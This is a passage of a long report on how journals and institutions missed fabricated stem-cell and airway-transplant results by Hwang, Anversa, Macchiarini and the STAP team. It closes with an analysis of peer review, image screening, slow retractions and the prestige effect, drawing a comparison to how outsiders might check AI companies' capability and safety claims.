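# How institutions missed fabricated breakthroughs in regenerative medicine, and what would catch overstated claims by AI labs

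## The four cases and the kinds of false claim

Regenerative medicine tries to grow, repair or replace damaged tissue, usually with stem cells. The field drew a great deal of money in the 2000s. By 2007 its publicly traded companies were worth $4.7 billion, more than fifteen times their value four years earlier, according to an analysis cited by Reuters (2022). Some of the field's most celebrated results were false. Between 2001 and 2014, the leading journals *Nature*, *Science* and *The Lancet* published findings from Piero Anversa in the United States, Hwang Woo-suk in South Korea, Paolo Macchiarini in Spain and Sweden, and Haruko Obokata in Japan that were later discredited. Leading universities and hospitals had supported all four researchers' findings. AI companies now publish striking claims about what their models can do and how safe they are, often based on evidence that only they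 hold. Understanding how respected institutions came to endorse false results in medicine can help in judging those claims.

### The biology behind the claims

A stem cell is an immature cell that can divide and turn into more specialised cells. Stem cells in adult tissue can become only a limited range of cell types; those in bone marrow, for example, make blood. Cells from an embryo a few days old can become any cell in the body, which biologists call pluripotency. Harvesting them destroys the embryo, and in 2001 the US government stopped funding most research on these cells. Any sign that adult cells could do more than biologists had thought therefore mattered politically as well as medically.

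A patient's immune system tends to attack tissue from another person. Hwang, a veterinarian at Seoul National University, proposed to avoid this by making embryos that were genetic copies of the patient. According to BioWorld, his team claimed to have taken the nuclei, which hold the DNA, from patients' skin cells and put them into human eggs after removing the eggs' own nuclei. Such an egg can start to divide as if fertilised, and after some days a biologist can remove stem cells from the early embryo and grow them in a dish. Stem cells that keep multiplying there are called a cell line. If the cloning has worked, the line's DNA matches the patient's.

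Obokata, a biochemist at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, claimed to have found a far simpler way to make pluripotent cells. In two papers published in January 2014, she and her co-authors reported that acid or physical pressure could turn spleen cells from newborn mice into pluripotent cells, according to Scientific American's *"Stress-Induced" Stem Cell Findings Are Retracted*. They named the effect stimulus-triggered acquisition of pluripotency, or STAP. They also reported that the new cells could form placenta, which other pluripotent cells do not normally do.

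A heart attack kills muscle, and the heart heals by forming a scar because it makes hardly any new muscle cells. In *Bone marrow cells regenerate infarcted myocardium* (2001), Anversa's group reported blocking a coronary artery in mice, then injecting bone marrow cells selected for a surface protein called c-kit into the wall beside the dead area. The group said that nine days later, new muscle filled 68% of the damaged part of the ventricle. It later claimed that the heart has its own stem cells, and that doctors could remove them, multiply them in a dish and inject them back.

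Macchiarini, a surgeon, replaced windpipes using scaffolds, tubes that supply the shape of the organ while the patient's own cells are supposed to turn them into living tissue. *Clinical transplantation of a tissue-engineered airway* (2008) describes the first operation. The team stripped a dead donor's windpipe of its cells and of the molecules that provoke rejection, then seeded it with lining cells and cartilage cells grown from the patient, a 30-year-old woman. They used it to replace the branch of the airway that leads to her left lung. Macchiarini later turned to made-to-order plastic scaffolds, and from 2011 he put these into three patients in Stockholm.

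### Four claims and how they fell

In some of these cases, private doubts, formal complaints and public findings came years apart, so a single date of exposure would be misleading. Anversa's case is the clearest example. Murry, Soonpaa and colleagues (2004) reported in *Haematopoietic stem cells do not transdifferentiate into cardiac myocytes in myocardial infarcts* that they could not find the new muscle, and two other groups published failures the same year. The fraud was discovered separately, and only because people inside the laboratory raised it.

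| Case | The claim | Journal and institution | Who first exposed it | From publication to exposure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang Woo-suk | A stem-cell line from a cloned human embryo (2004); eleven lines matched to patients (2005) | *Science*; Seoul National University | Ryu Young-joon, a former member of the laboratory, through the television programme *PD Notebook* | 22 months for the first paper and 7 for the second, up to the university's first finding | The university found both papers fabricated; Hwang resigned; a court convicted him of embezzlement |
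| Piero Anversa | Bone marrow cells, and later the heart's own stem cells, regrow heart muscle (from 2001) | *Nature*, *Circulation*, *The Lancet* and others; New York Medical College, then Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital | Three outside groups that could not repeat the result (2004); eight researchers who reported suspected fabrication (2012) | 3 years to the failed replications, 11 to the insiders' report, 17 to the public finding | Harvard and the Brigham called for 31 retractions; the Brigham and its parent paid $10 million to settle with the US government |
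| Paolo Macchiarini | A scaffold seeded with the patient's cells becomes a working airway (donor windpipe 2008, plastic 2011) | *The Lancet* and others; Hospital Clínic Barcelona, then the Karolinska Institute and Karolinska University Hospital | A Belgian researcher, then four doctors at the Stockholm hospital (2014) | For the plastic windpipes, 2½ years to the first complaint and 4 to a television exposé; for the 2008 paper, about 10 years | Findings of misconduct, retractions and a prison sentence of two and a half years |
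| STAP cells | Acid or pressure makes ordinary mouse cells pluripotent (January 2014) | *Nature*; RIKEN | Readers who noticed duplicated and manipulated images | Weeks | RIKEN found Obokata guilty of misconduct in April 2014; *Nature* retracted both papers in July |

No journal, university or hospital on this list uncovered the falsehood through its own routine checks. The Scientist's *Human embryo cloning, stem cell research--and journalism--in Korea* pointed out at the time that television reporters broke the Hwang story because they had a tip. The tip came from Ryu. He had been second author on the 2004 paper and had taken his name off the 2005 one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korean Cloning Scandal Takes Toll on Whistle-Blowers*.

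The outcomes are also less complete than a table makes them look. Reuters could identify only 19 retracted papers from Anversa's laboratory by 2022, because Harvard and the Brigham would not name the 31 papers. The original *Nature* paper was not among the 19. Reuters also counted at least 5,000 patients worldwide in studies of adult stem cells for the heart over two decades. Defenders of the field point out that most of those studies never drew an accusation of fraud, but much of the excitement behind them originated with Anversa. All three Stockholm patients with plastic windpipes died.

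### Fabrication, falsification, omission, error and hype

Fabrication means inventing data. Falsification means altering data, or leaving some out so that the rest is misleading. These are the two core forms of research misconduct. US federal policy also includes plagiarism and explicitly excludes honest error. Hype differs from both fabrication and falsification because the data may be real, but the author claims more than they support.

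Hwang's is the clear case of fabrication. McCook's *Hwang faked results, says panel* gives the university's interim count of the eleven lines in the 2005 paper. Two existed when he submitted it. Contamination had reportedly destroyed four others, nobody had confirmed that three more were stem-cell lines at all, and two had left no records. The team had made the data for all eleven from the two it had. The final report then found that neither of those two came from a patient's clone. The university's conclusions, reproduced in Bioethics Today's *Hwang Woo-suk Fabrication*, also found that the DNA fingerprints in the 2004 paper showed a perfect match between the line and the donor, but the cells themselves did not match her.

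Some of the inflation came from a loose definition of success rather than outright invention. The investigators noted that the team counted a colony of cells as a finished line when it first appeared, without the later tests that biologists require. The laboratory had also cloned an Afghan hound called Snuppy, which the same panel judged genuine. If the university had asked only whether Hwang was a competent cloner, it would have been reassured.

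Falsification is easiest to see in a paper on the age of heart cells that Anversa's group published in 2012. Nuclear tests in the 1950s raised the level of radioactive carbon in the environment, and older people absorbed more of it. If the heart never replaces its muscle cells, old hearts should therefore hold more of that carbon than young ones. Bruce Buchholz, a scientist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, measured 36 hearts from people aged 2 to 78 and sent the numbers to the group. He was stunned by the published version, according to *He Promised to Restore Damaged Hearts. Harvard Says It Was Scientific Malpractice*, a New York Times article carried by WRAL. Someone had changed his data so that old hearts looked like young ones. Reuters adds that the paper included measurements he had never made, which is fabrication, so tampering with a single dataset can involve both offences.

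In the Macchiarini case, the patient and the operation were real, but the account of how she fared was false. The 2008 paper reported that the graft worked at once and looked normal at four months. It did not mention a stent, a tube that surgeons insert to hold a collapsing airway open. Sweden's national board for research misconduct decided that silence about a bad outcome amounts to falsification, and *The Lancet* adopted that finding when it withdrew the paper (Retraction Watch, 2023).

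The date of the stent is in dispute. *The deadly legacy of a stem cell charlatan* (Rasko and Power, 2023) reports that the Barcelona hospital's medical director told *The Lancet* in 2018 that the airway had collapsed and needed a stent three weeks after surgery. The hospital has since replied that colleagues remembered it that way, but that the first stent in its records dates from October 2008, four months after the operation. On either account, the stent was in place before the paper reporting the graft as a success went online on 18 November 2008. The patient struggled with the transplant for eight years, until surgeons removed it together with her left lung.

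Honest error is harder to identify because the label depends on what the investigator believes about someone's intentions. University College London examined a later *Lancet* paper by Macchiarini's former collaborator Martin Birchall, about a child with a similar graft, and found that it played down the importance of a stent and overstated what the stem cells had done. The university attributed this to error and prescribed education and training, and two of its screening panels concluded that Birchall had not meant to mislead. That may be right, but the effect on readers was much the same as in Barcelona, because both papers credited stem cells with a recovery that owed a good deal to a stent.

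The papers on the plastic windpipes were labelled differently over time. In 2014, according to Karolinska Institutet's *The Macchiarini case*, the four Stockholm doctors complained that Macchiarini had described results in overly positive terms, which sounds like a complaint about hype. A year later the institute's vice-chancellor found that he had acted "without due care" but had not committed misconduct (Karolinska Institutet, 2015). In 2018 the institute reversed that finding, citing "fabricated and distorted descriptions" of the patients' conditions before and after surgery (Karolinska Institutet, *Seven researchers responsible for scientific misconduct in Macchiarini case*, 2018). The judges and the extent of their investigations changed, while the published words and the patients' histories stayed the same.

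The STAP papers contained several kinds of fault. RIKEN found Obokata guilty on two counts of misconduct, and the retraction notice then listed five further errors. Four were captions that did not describe their figures, which could have been carelessness if they were the only errors. The fifth was much worse, because the supposed STAP cells had a different genetic background from the mice they were said to come from.

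Roberto Bolli of the University of Louisville is the best example of hype without proven dishonesty. In 2011 he and Anversa presented early results from SCIPIO, a trial whose first stage involved injecting 16 patients with heart stem cells. His university's press release quoted him calling it possibly the "biggest revolution in cardiovascular medicine in my lifetime." A preliminary trial of 16 patients could not support that claim, whoever had prepared the cells. When *The Lancet* retracted the trial's paper in 2019, it blamed the work done in Anversa's laboratory and found that Bolli's laboratory had relied on that work in good faith.

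Sincerity, then, is a poor guide to whether a researcher has reported results truthfully. The Svea Court of Appeal (2023), which convicted Macchiarini of gross assault, did not question that he had hoped his method would work. Obokata and her senior co-author Charles Vacanti agreed to retract the STAP papers but continued to maintain that the effect was real. Anversa, at 80, still insisted that his results were sound and that a colleague had altered the data without his knowledge. Believing in a treatment may make it easier to report its results falsely.

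### What makes a claim inflated

An inflated claim is one stronger than its maker's evidence supported at the time, whether through fraud, omission or overconfidence. Critics can identify one without knowing the maker's motive. A claim can be inflated even if it later proves true, though that part of the definition needs some defence.

A later success does not vindicate a fabricated claim. In 2013 Shoukhrat Mitalipov and colleagues at Oregon Health & Science University derived stem cells from cloned human embryos, much as Hwang said he had done nine years earlier. This does not vindicate Hwang, because he had no such cells in 2004 and scientists and patients had no sound basis for relying on his word. The STAP notice likewise left open whether the phenomenon was real. Even if another laboratory had later produced it, Obokata's figures would still have been based on the wrong mice.

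A claim can also be false without being inflated. A careful team can publish exactly what its evidence showed and still turn out to be wrong through bad luck. If institutions punished that, they would teach researchers to publish less. Anversa's hypothesis could in principle have failed this way. *Regenerating the field of cardiovascular cell therapy* (*Nature Biotechnology*, 2019) judged the premise that bone marrow cells or resident heart cells regrow muscle "largely disproven", as happens to many honest ideas. His case is different because his laboratory falsified evidence.

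A critic therefore has to find out what the claimant knew, and when. In Barcelona that meant checking when a stent was placed, and in Seoul how many cell lines were in the incubator on the day the paper went to *Science*.

The same test applies to AI developers. A capability claim is a developer's statement about what a model can do, such as that it solves a given share of a set of mathematics problems. A safety claim is a developer's statement that a model's risks are low or that its safeguards work. Developers make many claims of both kinds in system cards, the documents they publish with models to report test results and known risks. Suppose a developer ran a test ten times and published only the best score, without mentioning the other nine runs. The capability claim would be inflated even if the next version of the model reached that score every time.

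This report compares these companies with four biology laboratories for three reasons, without accusing the companies of fraud. First, their claims are striking and attract large sums of money. Second, the claims have a prestigious name behind them, which people can accept in place of evidence. Alan Trounson, a reproductive biologist in Australia, told *Nature* that the success rate in Hwang's 2005 paper had come as a shock but that the quality of the journal and the additional authors lent it credibility, in the account that BioEd Online reproduces. Third, and most important, whoever makes the claim holds the evidence.

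In three of the four cases, that last condition decided who could expose the falsehood. The Korean broadcaster MBC, which made *PD Notebook*, obtained five samples from Hwang's cell lines and tissue from the patients, and sent both to an independent laboratory. One line did not match its patient, according to EBSCO's *Scientist Is Indicted for Faking His Research on Creating Stem Cells*. Readers of *Science* could not have run that test. Buchholz could catch the altered carbon figures because he had produced the originals, and the Stockholm doctors could see the state of Macchiarini's patients. Anversa's outside critics had shown by 2004 that they could not get his result, but they could not show why. STAP was the exception, because the manipulated images were in the published paper and readers needed only weeks to expose them.

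Outsiders can test some AI claims but not others. When a company releases a model, anyone can try it, and an exaggerated claim about its abilities may not last much longer than the STAP claim did. If the company keeps a model to itself, outsiders can't try it or read the logs behind a statement that its safeguards held unless the company gives them access. The AI case is also harder because a company can write and publish its own system card and sell the product it describes, whereas Hwang and Anversa at least had to get past a journal's referees.

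## What peer review can and cannot detect

In peer review, a journal's editors ask a few scientists in the same field, called referees, whether a manuscript deserves publication. Referees usually work unpaid and anonymously, and the editors make the final decision. The STAP papers show most clearly how a false result can pass this check, because the referees' confidential reports at both *Science* and *Nature* became public in September 2014.

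### What a referee receives

The authors submit a text, figures, a description of their methods and usually supplementary material. An editor reads the submission and either rejects it at once or sends it to two or three referees. In *Interview with Nature on their editorial process in wake of STAP* (2014), a *Nature* spokesperson told Paul Knoepfler, a stem-cell biologist who runs a blog, that editors avoid choosing referees who work in the authors' department or often publish with them, but otherwise depend on referees to disclose their conflicts of interest.

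Each referee reads the manuscript and writes a report. The editor then rejects the paper, accepts it or asks for a revision. If the authors revise it, the editor decides whether to send the new version to the same referees, new ones or none.

The material sent to referees leaves out most of what a fraud investigator would want. Referees rarely see laboratory notebooks, original instrument files or the photographs that the authors did not choose. They receive no cells, mice or patient medical files, and they cannot ask junior laboratory staff what happened on a particular day. The referees of papers by Hwang, Anversa and Macchiarini therefore never saw the cells, carbon measurements and patient records that contradicted those papers.

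A referee can ask for another experiment, but the authors run it and report the result, so someone willing to invent data may invent that result too.

A referee can catch problems that show in the paper itself, such as a missing control, a measurement that makes no biological sense, a conclusion that goes further than the data, or a visible join in an image. The referees who read the STAP work caught many problems of this kind.

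### The warning at *Science*

In 2012 Obokata's team sent *Science* a manuscript titled "Stress altered somatic cells capable of forming an embryo". An editor rejected it on 21 August and enclosed three peer reviews. Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers, later obtained and published the reviews.

The team had used mice with a green fluorescent protein gene that switched on when a gene typical of pluripotent cells became active, so green cells were an important sign of success. One referee objected that stressed and dying cells often turn green in such experiments, and wrote that the green colonies that grew later were more likely to be embryonic stem cells that had contaminated the experiment from other cultures in the same laboratory.

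The only evidence against the referee's suspicion that STAP cells were stray embryonic cells was a doctored image. T cells, a kind of white blood cell, permanently cut and rejoin part of their DNA as they mature. If mice grown from STAP cells carried the rearranged DNA, the cells must have started out as mature T cells and could not be stray embryonic ones. The evidence for the rearrangement was an image of a gel, which separates DNA fragments by size, with each sample in its own lane. The referee noticed that two of the lanes came from somewhere else. "This figure has been reconstructed," the referee wrote, adding that authors normally mark such joins with thin white lines.

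The other two referees were about as critical. One listed 21 points and thought the same DNA test was flawed, because mice that descend from a single cell should all show one rearrangement, but these showed a mixture. This referee also noticed that some pluripotency genes appeared to be 12 to 14 times as active as a standard reference gene, when they normally reach a small fraction of its level. The other referee noticed that a protein that belongs inside the cell nucleus appeared outside it, and that some controls were missing. All three referees asked for a much fuller account of the work.

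*Contaminants Could've Accounted for STAP* (Grens) reports that RIKEN's investigators explained the result in December 2014. Embryonic stem cells, with signs of three separate lines, had probably contaminated the original cultures. A referee had suspected embryonic stem cell contamination 28 months earlier from the manuscript alone, but could not confirm it without cells to test.

The editor suggested in a letter that the comments might help Obokata prepare the manuscript for another journal, but she later told RIKEN's investigators that she had not considered them carefully. The investigators concluded that the suspicious lane was probably lane 3 of a spliced image that appeared in one of the *Nature* papers, 17 months after the referee had caught the problem.

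*Cell* and *Nature* had also turned down early versions. Referees at a new journal normally don't see earlier reviews, so authors who keep resubmitting may eventually find a group that misses the problem. One Retraction Watch reader proposed that journals require authors to disclose earlier rejections and reviews. Another objected that some reviews are unfair or vindictive, and that a paper may have improved a great deal since. Both points are reasonable. The second reader mentioned a journal that lets authors submit old reviews voluntarily, but a voluntary policy would not have helped here, since an author with a doctored gel has every reason to leave out the review that mentions it.

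### How *Nature* came to publish

*Nature* received a new submission on 10 March 2013 and sent back its referees' comments on 4 April. The referees were excited, but all three concluded that the data could not support such radical claims, according to Retraction Watch's *“Potentially groundbreaking,” “highly provocative:” Nature STAP stem cell peer reviews published*. One criticized the method as "magical".

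In hindsight, two of the referees' comments matter most. One referee wrote that it was of paramount importance for the authors to give a "full step by step account of their method". A referee also asked about a chimaera, a mouse grown from an embryo injected with other cells. The injected cells supposedly came from a black strain of mouse, but the chimaera was not black. This was an early hint that the cells did not come from the animals named in the paper.

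*Nature* accepted the papers on 20 December 2013 and published them the following month. Wakayama, the co-author who made the chimaeras, told *Science* that Obokata had shown him the reviews and that he had advised only on the mouse experiments. He did not know whether the revised papers had gone back to the referees.

In *STAP papers blistered by Nature's own reviewers were then accepted*, Knoepfler compared the reviews with the published versions and felt that not much had fundamentally improved. A commenter on his blog replied that the referees might have seen the revision and approved it. Science News found it unclear how much the manuscripts had been revised. Whether the referees approved the revision matters for fixing the process. If the editors overrode them, the referees had done their job and the editors' judgement failed. If new data satisfied the referees, they were persuaded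 by evidence from the same people whose evidence they had doubted. Either way, the papers came out without the full protocol that a referee had asked for.

### *Nature*'s argument that nobody could have known

The journal retracted both papers on 2 July 2014 and published an editorial defending its referees and editors. Retraction Watch's *STAP stem cell papers officially retracted* quotes the main passages. The argument has four steps:

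1. Referees must take on trust that the data are what the authors say they are, and they were right to do so here.
2. The authors had misrepresented data that were essential to their claims. Figures that supposedly showed different cells and different embryos showed the same ones.
3. The faults that readers spotted in the first weeks, such as errors in figures and plagiarised text, did not fundamentally undermine the conclusions.
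4. The editors and referees therefore "could not have detected the problems that fatally undermined the papers".

The point about trust accurately describes how refereeing works, and it would be hard to run a journal in any other way. But a referee is free to be suspicious, and the one at *Science* was. *Nature*'s editors also saw that such a surprising result needed confirmation, but they sought it from people whose names were on the papers, some of them very eminent. Before publishing, they asked whether the co-authors' laboratories had independently replicated the results and were assured that they had. In the editorial, they regretted leaving those assurances out of the papers' statements on who did what.

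The defence of peer reviewers is strongest on the mislabelled figures. According to the retraction notice, the authors presented two photographs of one embryo as embryos of two different types, and nobody could have known that from looking at the photographs.

A DNA test can detect the mismatch between the cells and the mice. The donor mice carried two copies of the green-protein gene on chromosome 18. The supposed STAP lines had only one copy, at a different site, which matched mice and embryonic stem cells already in Wakayama's laboratory. Referees could not have run the test from their desks, but the editors could have asked a laboratory outside the collaboration to do it before they accepted the papers. The editors had no access to the report written for *Science*, but the question about the mouse that was not black gave similar grounds for doubt.

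An anonymous scientist commenting at Retraction Watch credited *Nature*'s referees with asking for genetic data on the cells. When outsiders obtained the sequences, the scientist wrote, they found a mouse strain and sex that did not match the paper. If that is right, the referees helped most by getting data published that other people could check.

The early findings seem to undermine the conclusions. The spliced gel was evidence for the central claim, that mature cells had changed their nature. RIKEN's *Interim report on the investigation of the Obokata et al. articles* (2014) lists the inserted lane as one of six problems it was examining, and RIKEN later judged it one of two instances of misconduct. The copied text looks less serious because it described a routine method for examining chromosomes. But someone who copies a method from another paper may not have followed it, and RIKEN was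 also investigating whether the description matched what the team had done.

The plagiarism also shows that a check can be in place and still fail. *Nature*'s spokesperson told Knoepfler that the journal ran all its published papers through software that compares their text with a database of earlier work, and that the software had found nothing. *Nature*'s news reporters later explained that the database did not include the journal the passage was copied from. This was bad luck more than negligence, but readers found the copied passage within weeks, so it's hard to say that nobody could have caught it.

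The missing protocol fits the argument worst of all, because no deception hid it. A referee had asked for it in writing, and the editors could see that the final manuscript lacked it. A full protocol would have made it easier for other laboratories to test the method promptly, and the STAP claim would have come into doubt sooner. *Results of an attempt to reproduce the STAP phenomenon* reports that Obokata herself failed to repeat the work under close monitoring later that year, when she had from July to the end of November to do it.

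The editorial seems to confuse two meanings of "detect". Proving that Obokata's figures were false did require an institution that could seize notebooks and test cells. Deciding that the evidence was too weak to publish required much less, and the referees at three journals had already given the reasons. *Taking responsibility for peer review, STAP edition* (2014), a post on the scientist's blog NeuroDojo, makes the objection by asking "what is the point of peer review?" if nobody could have caught the problems.

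Referees write long, sceptical reports on nearly every surprising paper, including the ones that turn out to be right, so editors who rejected every paper that a referee found incredible would lose some real discoveries. A reader who went through the leaked reviews pointed out that only one of the six main reports, three from each journal, mentioned the doctored image. Another replied that scientists who are trying to understand an experiment do not read like detectives. These points defend the referees well, but they are a weaker defence of *Nature*'s editors, who could have asked for the original gel and the protocol without rejecting anything. Their editorial did admit "flaws in *Nature*'s procedures", as quoted by Scientific American.

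### What *Science* had already learned from Hwang

*Science* had faced the same question in 2006. After retracting Hwang's two papers that January, it asked a committee led by John Brauman, a Stanford chemist, to examine how its editors had handled them. The committee read the original submissions, the reviews, the revisions and the editors' notes. It found that the editors had followed their procedures and had made a "substantially greater" effort than they did for most papers, according to *Committee review of stem-cell fraud finds editors followed all rules* (2006), a press release from the association that publishes *Science*.

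Three of the committee's six members, including Brauman, sat on the journal's senior editorial board, though the association called the committee independent. The committee's praise of the editors therefore deserves some caution. But it also concluded that a procedure that assumes honesty cannot cope with authors who intend to deceive, and that the prestige of a paper in *Science* gives some people a reason to cheat.

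The committee made four main recommendations. Editors should identify "high-risk" papers, such as those with counterintuitive results or obvious political and media interest, and examine them much more closely. They should establish what each author did, publish more primary data alongside papers, and agree on common standards with other leading journals, including *Nature*. The committee also proposed auditing selected papers and others chosen at random. It did not think editors could examine every manuscript this closely, since *Science* received about 12,000 in 2005 and accepted roughly eight percent.

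Donald Kennedy, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, accepted the panel's main findings. He said that authors might have to state their individual roles and, when questions arose, supply original data, images or materials. Fodor reported in *Panel recommends changes at Science* that Kennedy expected perhaps ten high-risk papers a year or fewer. Kennedy worried about what would be lost by giving up trust, and he did not want editors to start examining papers from countries like South Korea more closely.

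Other editors were not convinced. Mike Rossner of the *Journal of Cell Biology* told Fodor that every manuscript should meet the same standard for data integrity, whatever its visibility. Christine Laine of *Annals of Internal Medicine* doubted that anyone could define the suspicious category in advance. Richard Rothenberg of *Annals of Epidemiology* thought that some fraud was unavoidable and that stricter checks were futile. Even Kennedy did not think the new procedures would necessarily have stopped the Hwang papers. Brauman answered that journals can deter fraud even if they cannot detect all of it.

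Kennedy was probably right, because more primary data would have meant more DNA fingerprints from Hwang's laboratory, which had already produced fingerprints for lines that did not exist. An outside laboratory exposed him by testing the cells themselves. The committee urged *Science* to reconsider its policies on biological samples, and Kennedy's list of things that editors might request included materials. Of everything on that list, requesting materials comes closest to a check that would have worked, provided that someone other than the author tested them.

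Referees of an AI company's system card would face the same limit. They could point out a badly designed test or a conclusion the scores did not support, but they could not tell how many runs the company had left out.

The 2006 committee included an editor from *Nature* and asked for common standards on authors' roles. In 2014, *Nature*'s editors regretted that the journal's author statements had still left out who claimed to have replicated what. The Japan Times' *We failed to learn lessons, says journal Nature* (2014) reported that the editors said they had failed to learn from the Hwang case.

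### Screening images

The STAP case did lead *Nature* to pay more attention to images. Until 2014 the journal checked images in only a small proportion of the papers it accepted, and a spokeswoman confirmed that it had not checked those in the STAP papers. In the editorial, the editors promised to check many more papers but had not yet decided how many. They told Knoepfler that they lacked the resources to compare large numbers of panels with each other.

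They had other reasons to act. *Nature* normally retracted one or two research papers a year. It retracted six in 2013 and seven more by early October 2014, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature facing considerable rise in retractions* (2014).

Large publishers now routinely screen submitted papers. At Springer Nature, which now publishes *Nature*, in-house editors and more than 180,000 outside academic editors look for plagiarism, image manipulation and other problems when a paper first arrives, according to the publisher's *Research Integrity*. A specialist team can make further checks after peer review if something looks wrong. According to the 2025 version of *Research Integrity*, AI tools now support the checks before publication, with people overseeing them. In January 2024, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, Holden Thorp, announced that its family of journals would use Proofig, a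 program that searches for altered or reused images.

Programs of this kind split a figure into its panels and compare them, allowing for rotation, cropping and changes of brightness. They can also flag abrupt changes in background, such as a join between two lanes of a gel. An editor then decides whether there is an innocent explanation. Such a program would have had a good chance of flagging the spliced lane in the STAP papers. It might also have matched the two images of mouse placenta that RIKEN found strongly alike. RIKEN attributed the resemblance to a figure left in by mistake.

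Other STAP images would have been harder to detect. RIKEN found that some closely resembled pictures in Obokata's doctoral dissertation, and a program could match those only if it had the dissertation. For the two photographs of one embryo, the error was in the label, and the images themselves were different, so there was no duplicate to find.

Many false claims involve no suspicious image. Image screening would not have caught Macchiarini's failure to mention the stent or the altered carbon data in Anversa's paper, and a clean screening report might have made an editor slightly more confident in both papers.

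Two retractions from December 2026 suggest that detecting problems in papers still depends heavily on outsiders with unusual knowledge. One was of a 2019 article in the *American Economic Review* about a work programme in Italy after the Second World War. According to Retraction Watch's *Journal’s investigation into paper finds modern text in images* (2026), the journal retracted the article after a font specialist noticed modern type in documents supposedly from the period. Referees would not normally check the fonts in such documents.

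Retraction Watch's *Group gets second retraction of work on cardiac stem cell therapy* (2026) described a case closer to Anversa's. A BMC journal retracted a 2023 study that had appeared to show that stem cells benefit the heart. More than a year earlier, an outside critic had questioned the patients' treatment and discrepancies in the data. Some of the same authors had had another paper retracted only months before this one.

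### After publication

Chris Mason of University College London told the Science Media Centre that peer review continues after a journal accepts a paper, when the wider field examines it with even greater rigour. The STAP case supports his view, since the papers appeared in late January 2014 and RIKEN's compliance office had heard the first concerns by 13 February. But journals are much slower to correct the record once someone has found a fault.

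Part of the delay comes from the rules. A *Nature* editor explained the journal's retraction procedure at a 2014 forum of the Molecular Biology Society of Japan (MBSJ), which has published the record. All the co-authors sign a statement specifying the error and submit it to the editors, who may consult referees. Wakayama had been calling for retraction since March 2014, but Obokata agreed to retract both papers only on 4 June, after RIKEN had told her to in May. The retraction was still quick by the standards of the field.

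*The Lancet* was slow in its handling of Macchiarini. In August 2015 the Karolinska Institute, his employer, cleared him of misconduct. Within weeks *The Lancet*, which had published his work, relied on that verdict to run an editorial headlined "Paolo Macchiarini is not guilty of scientific misconduct". About six months after the verdict, in February 2016, the institute announced that it might reopen the case following a Swedish documentary series, as Vence reported in *Organ Engineer Re-examined for Misconduct*.

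The journal retracted two of his papers in July 2018 at the institute's request. The institute's president, Ole Petter Ottersen, said the research had no ethical permit and the source data did not support the clinical findings (Medical Xpress, 2018). No referee could have discovered either problem from a manuscript.

That left the 2008 Barcelona paper and a later article on the same patient's condition after five years. *The Lancet* resisted calls to retract the 2008 paper and argued that the hospital in Barcelona should investigate, according to BMJ Group. The argument has some merit, because a journal cannot demand medical records, and editors who retract on a critic's word will sometimes ruin an honest author. But the hospital's medical director had already told the journal about the collapsed airway in 2018, so waiting for the hospital was no longer a reason to keep the paper.

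*The Lancet* attached a formal warning, called an expression of concern, to both articles on 8 February 2023, according to *Swedish investigation spoils Macchiarini cover up at Lancet* (2023), a post on For Better Science, a blog that campaigns fiercely against research fraud. The journal retracted both articles later that year, after Sweden's national misconduct board had ruled and almost 15 years after the 2008 paper was published. Retraction Watch reported that the notice for the follow-up article listed three falsified figures.

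False claims also spread to later papers. *Transplant International* retracted a 2012 review by Macchiarini and three colleagues that had cited the Barcelona paper, as the journal explains in *A Retraction of the Review Article*. Two other papers about the same operation, both in *Biomaterials*, had not been retracted as of August 2026. Both reported that the patient was healthy a year after surgery and that the graft was working well, and one called her "fully active and well".

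In July 2025, Patricia Murray, a stem-cell biologist at the University of Liverpool, and Peter Wilmshurst, a retired cardiologist, asked the editor of *Biomaterials* to retract two Macchiarini papers, from 2009 and 2010. They had found a contradiction that could be seen without access to medical records. The 2009 paper presents two images as tissue sampled after the transplant, and the 2010 paper presents the same images as tissue sampled before it. Any reader could see this by comparing the two articles, but a referee reads one manuscript at a time. Retraction Watch's *Elsevier to 'soon investigate' two Macchiarini papers* describes what followed the request.

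Loredana De Bartolo, a co-author of the 2010 paper, said that Macchiarini had supplied the images, her group had used them in good faith and the paper's calculations did not depend on them. She saw no grounds for retraction. Macchiarini said he had heard nothing about the request and pointed out that he was neither first nor last author on either paper. The editor did not reply to the letter. Staff at Elsevier, the publisher, told Wilmshurst in September 2025 that an investigation was under way, and the journal's publisher called it a "serious case" that a central ethics team was handling.

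On 26 August 2026, more than a year after the letter, a spokesperson for Elsevier told Retraction Watch that the company would "soon investigate the two articles", but could not confirm that any investigation had begun. Elsevier has been willing to retract Macchiarini's work, with nine papers retracted in recent years, and it has to examine each paper separately. But it has also been slow in another case. In November 2026 it was still investigating a plagiarism complaint after a year, even though the complaint came with an author's own request for retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *A year after plagiarism allegations and author’s retraction request* (2026).

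Wilmshurst worries that a surgeon who comes across one of the *Biomaterials* papers in a few years may never look up the retracted *Lancet* article, and may conclude that the operation works.

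## Reputation taken as evidence

The prestige effect is the tendency to check a claim less because of who makes it or who has already endorsed it. For example, a surgeon might trust an operation because a famous journal described it. The effect can also influence referees, editors, employers and other scientists, even when they are all honest.

Relying on a track record is often sensible, because a track record is a set of earlier claims that other people have tested. If outsiders have followed up a surgeon's patients several times and his reports have held up, his next report of the same kind deserves more belief than a stranger's. Prestige, by contrast, can build up without anyone testing anything. A paper in *The Lancet* can lead to a post at a famous university, and the post makes the next paper more convincing. Anyone who relies on a track record should also look again when a credible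 report contradicts it. The managers who recruited Paolo Macchiarini to Stockholm in 2010 received several such reports in about a week, and the institute still hired him.

### Macchiarini's recruitment

The board of the Karolinska Institute ordered an external inquiry in February 2016, after a Swedish television series had exposed Macchiarini. Sten Heckscher, a former president of Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court, ran it with a journalist and a biochemist. According to their report, *Karolinska Institutet and the Macchiarini case* (Heckscher, Carlberg and Gahmberg, 2016), the vice-chancellor, Harriet Wallberg-Henriksson, initiated Macchiarini's recruitment in autumn 2009. She dealt with him personally during the process, although the institute's rules delegated the matter to others. The head of the department that would employ him had the impression that the decision was already final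 and the remaining steps were a formality.

Fourteen of the institute's researchers also jointly recommended him, according to an article in the Swedish newspaper *Dagens Medicin* relayed by For Better Science (2016). They expected airway transplants to be running within three months of his arrival, and they asked the institute and the county council to shorten their decision-making.

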